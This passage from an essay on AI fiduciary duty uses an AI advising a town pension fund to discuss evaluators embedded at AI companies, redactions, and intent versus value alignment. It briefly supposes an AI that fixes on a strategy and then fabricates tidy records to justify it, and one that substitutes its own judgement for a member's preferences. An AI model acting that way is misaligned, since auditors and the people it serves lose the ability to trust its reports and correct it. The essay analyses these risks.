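A computer could check the proof, and the board could rely on it without understanding it. But the proof would not show that real markets will follow model M, because that depends on future events. It would also not show that a 2 per cent risk is worth taking for an extra $6 million a year, because that depends on what the town's employees and pensioners care about. To prove that the strategy is good for them, the AI would first need a formal statement of "good for them", and no group of experts has vetted one.

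A false proof also fails as soon as a sound checker examines it, while a bad strategy can look good for years. The fund has an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years without the big loss if the risk really is 2 per cent a year, and a 54 per cent chance if it is 6 per cent. The board would therefore learn very little from ten good years about which figure was right.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

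The board can't inspect the AI itself, so it would have to rely on people who can. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

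OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These limits can matter a good deal. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR reached a clear conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers had to trust METR's judgement, much as a patient relies on a doctor who has read the drug company's warning.

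Withholding information is sometimes justified. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These findings were unrelated to the lattice results. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Publishing the details at once could have helped attackers. But readers can't tell whether a redacted paragraph protects the public or the company. Evaluators could reduce this problem by stating what each redaction concerns and whether it hides anything that would change a reader's mind.

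Embedded evaluators also examine an AI model in general, not its plan for one town's pensions. Their work resembles testing a drug before it goes on sale. The pension board would still need someone who knows the town's circumstances to assess the plan, much as a doctor decides whether a drug suits a particular patient.

### Does serving someone's interests require learning their values?

Intent alignment seems more modest than value alignment, because the AI only has to try to do what its principal wants. The pension fund suggests that the difference may shrink as AI becomes more capable. The argument runs like this:

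1. The board wants a strategy that is good for the fund's members, but can't tell which strategy that is.
2. Its approval therefore doesn't show that the AI has found one. The AI needs a duty to serve the members' interests, whatever the board signs.
3. To carry out that duty, the AI must compare outcomes that help and harm different people, such as lower pensions for the retired and higher contributions from the young.
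4. The board's instructions don't settle these comparisons, and many members have never thought about them.
5. The AI must therefore work out what the members value. An AI built only to follow its principal's intentions ends up having to learn their deeper values.

Benthall and Shekman show where this leads in practice. They distinguish a duty to obey the principal from a duty to serve the principal's best interests, and favour the second for AI because instructions to a complex system are always incomplete. They then suggest that a designer could estimate people's interests by training a model on their behaviour, their stated preferences or measures of their well-being. The model would supply the reward *r* in a standard equation for making decisions over time:

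V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β × expected V(s′) ]

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is an action, and *s′* is the situation that follows. The value of a situation is the immediate reward from the best action plus the expected value of what comes next. The number β, between 0 and 1, determines how much the future counts.

A small change in β can change the AI's advice. A pension payment of $1,000 in twenty years counts as $544 today if β is 0.97 a year, but only $234 if β is 0.93. The lower β makes a strategy that raises pensions now and endangers them later look far better.

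The members' behaviour may not show which number is right, because many different sets of values can explain the same actions and people sometimes act against their own interests. A bus driver who saves nothing may not care much about old age, may have no money to spare, or may keep putting off saving. Benthall and Shekman point out that people may want a fiduciary because they can't act in their own best interest. They mention a proposal that an adviser should learn what clients value and then plan more patiently than the clients do. That might help the driver, but the AI would be replacing his preference with one it considered wiser.

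Combining everyone's values is also difficult. If the AI averaged members' answers about how much risk to take, a young teacher who expected cautious answers from the pensioners could exaggerate her appetite for risk to pull the average up. Trustees have a legal duty of impartiality, but they may favour one group in a particular decision as long as they don't do so out of self-interest or favouritism. The duty does not define the right balance between groups.

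There are three good replies to the argument, all of which reduce how much the AI has to learn about values.

A narrow mandate lets an AI ignore most of what people care about. Under the prudent investor rule, which many American states have adopted, a trustee serves the beneficiaries by seeking the best return for a given level of risk. The trustee does not have to ask what makes them happy, or sell shares that one of them dislikes for political reasons. This works because nearly everyone prefers more money at the same risk. But the rule does not determine how much risk the beneficiaries should take. It could also let an AI that manages a fund raise returns by buying up flats in a town and increasing the rents, even if many of the tenants belong to the fund.

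Mistakes about values do less harm when actions can be reversed. Benthall and Shekman give the example of an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident, which it can do without a theory of what the user really wanted. The pension AI could begin with 2 per cent of the fund, or $8 million, so that a 30 per cent loss would cost $2.4 million instead of $120 million. Desai and Riedl want AI agents to explain themselves in ways that help users see when they should undo an action, and a small trial would give the board time to do so. But even if the AI's estimate was right, a two-year trial would have a 96 per cent chance of passing without the rare loss, so the board would learn little about the main danger before committing the rest of the fund.

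The law can also define a duty by the process someone follows. American courts apply a business judgement rule to company directors, which protects an informed decision made in good faith even if it turns out badly. An AI's duty could similarly be to compare at least five strategies, test each against past crashes, reveal every fee, ask members what losses they could bear, and record its reasons. An auditor could check all this without deciding which strategy was best. But the AI could settle on a strategy first and then produce perfect records to support it, as some human advisers do. Nobody yet has a dependable way to check whether an AI acted in good faith.

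These replies work well for routine decisions, where people's interests are similar and mistakes are small. They work less well for the board's strategy, because someone still has to decide how much risk the members should accept. The board and the members know things about this that the AI doesn't. They can't check the model of the market, but they can say whether they would accept a one-in-three chance of losing $120 million over twenty years in exchange for an average of $6 million more a year. Kolt describes research on AI agents that remain uncertain about their principal's goals and so have a reason to ask. Such an AI would handle the trading itself and ask the people whose pensions are at stake whether they accept the risk.
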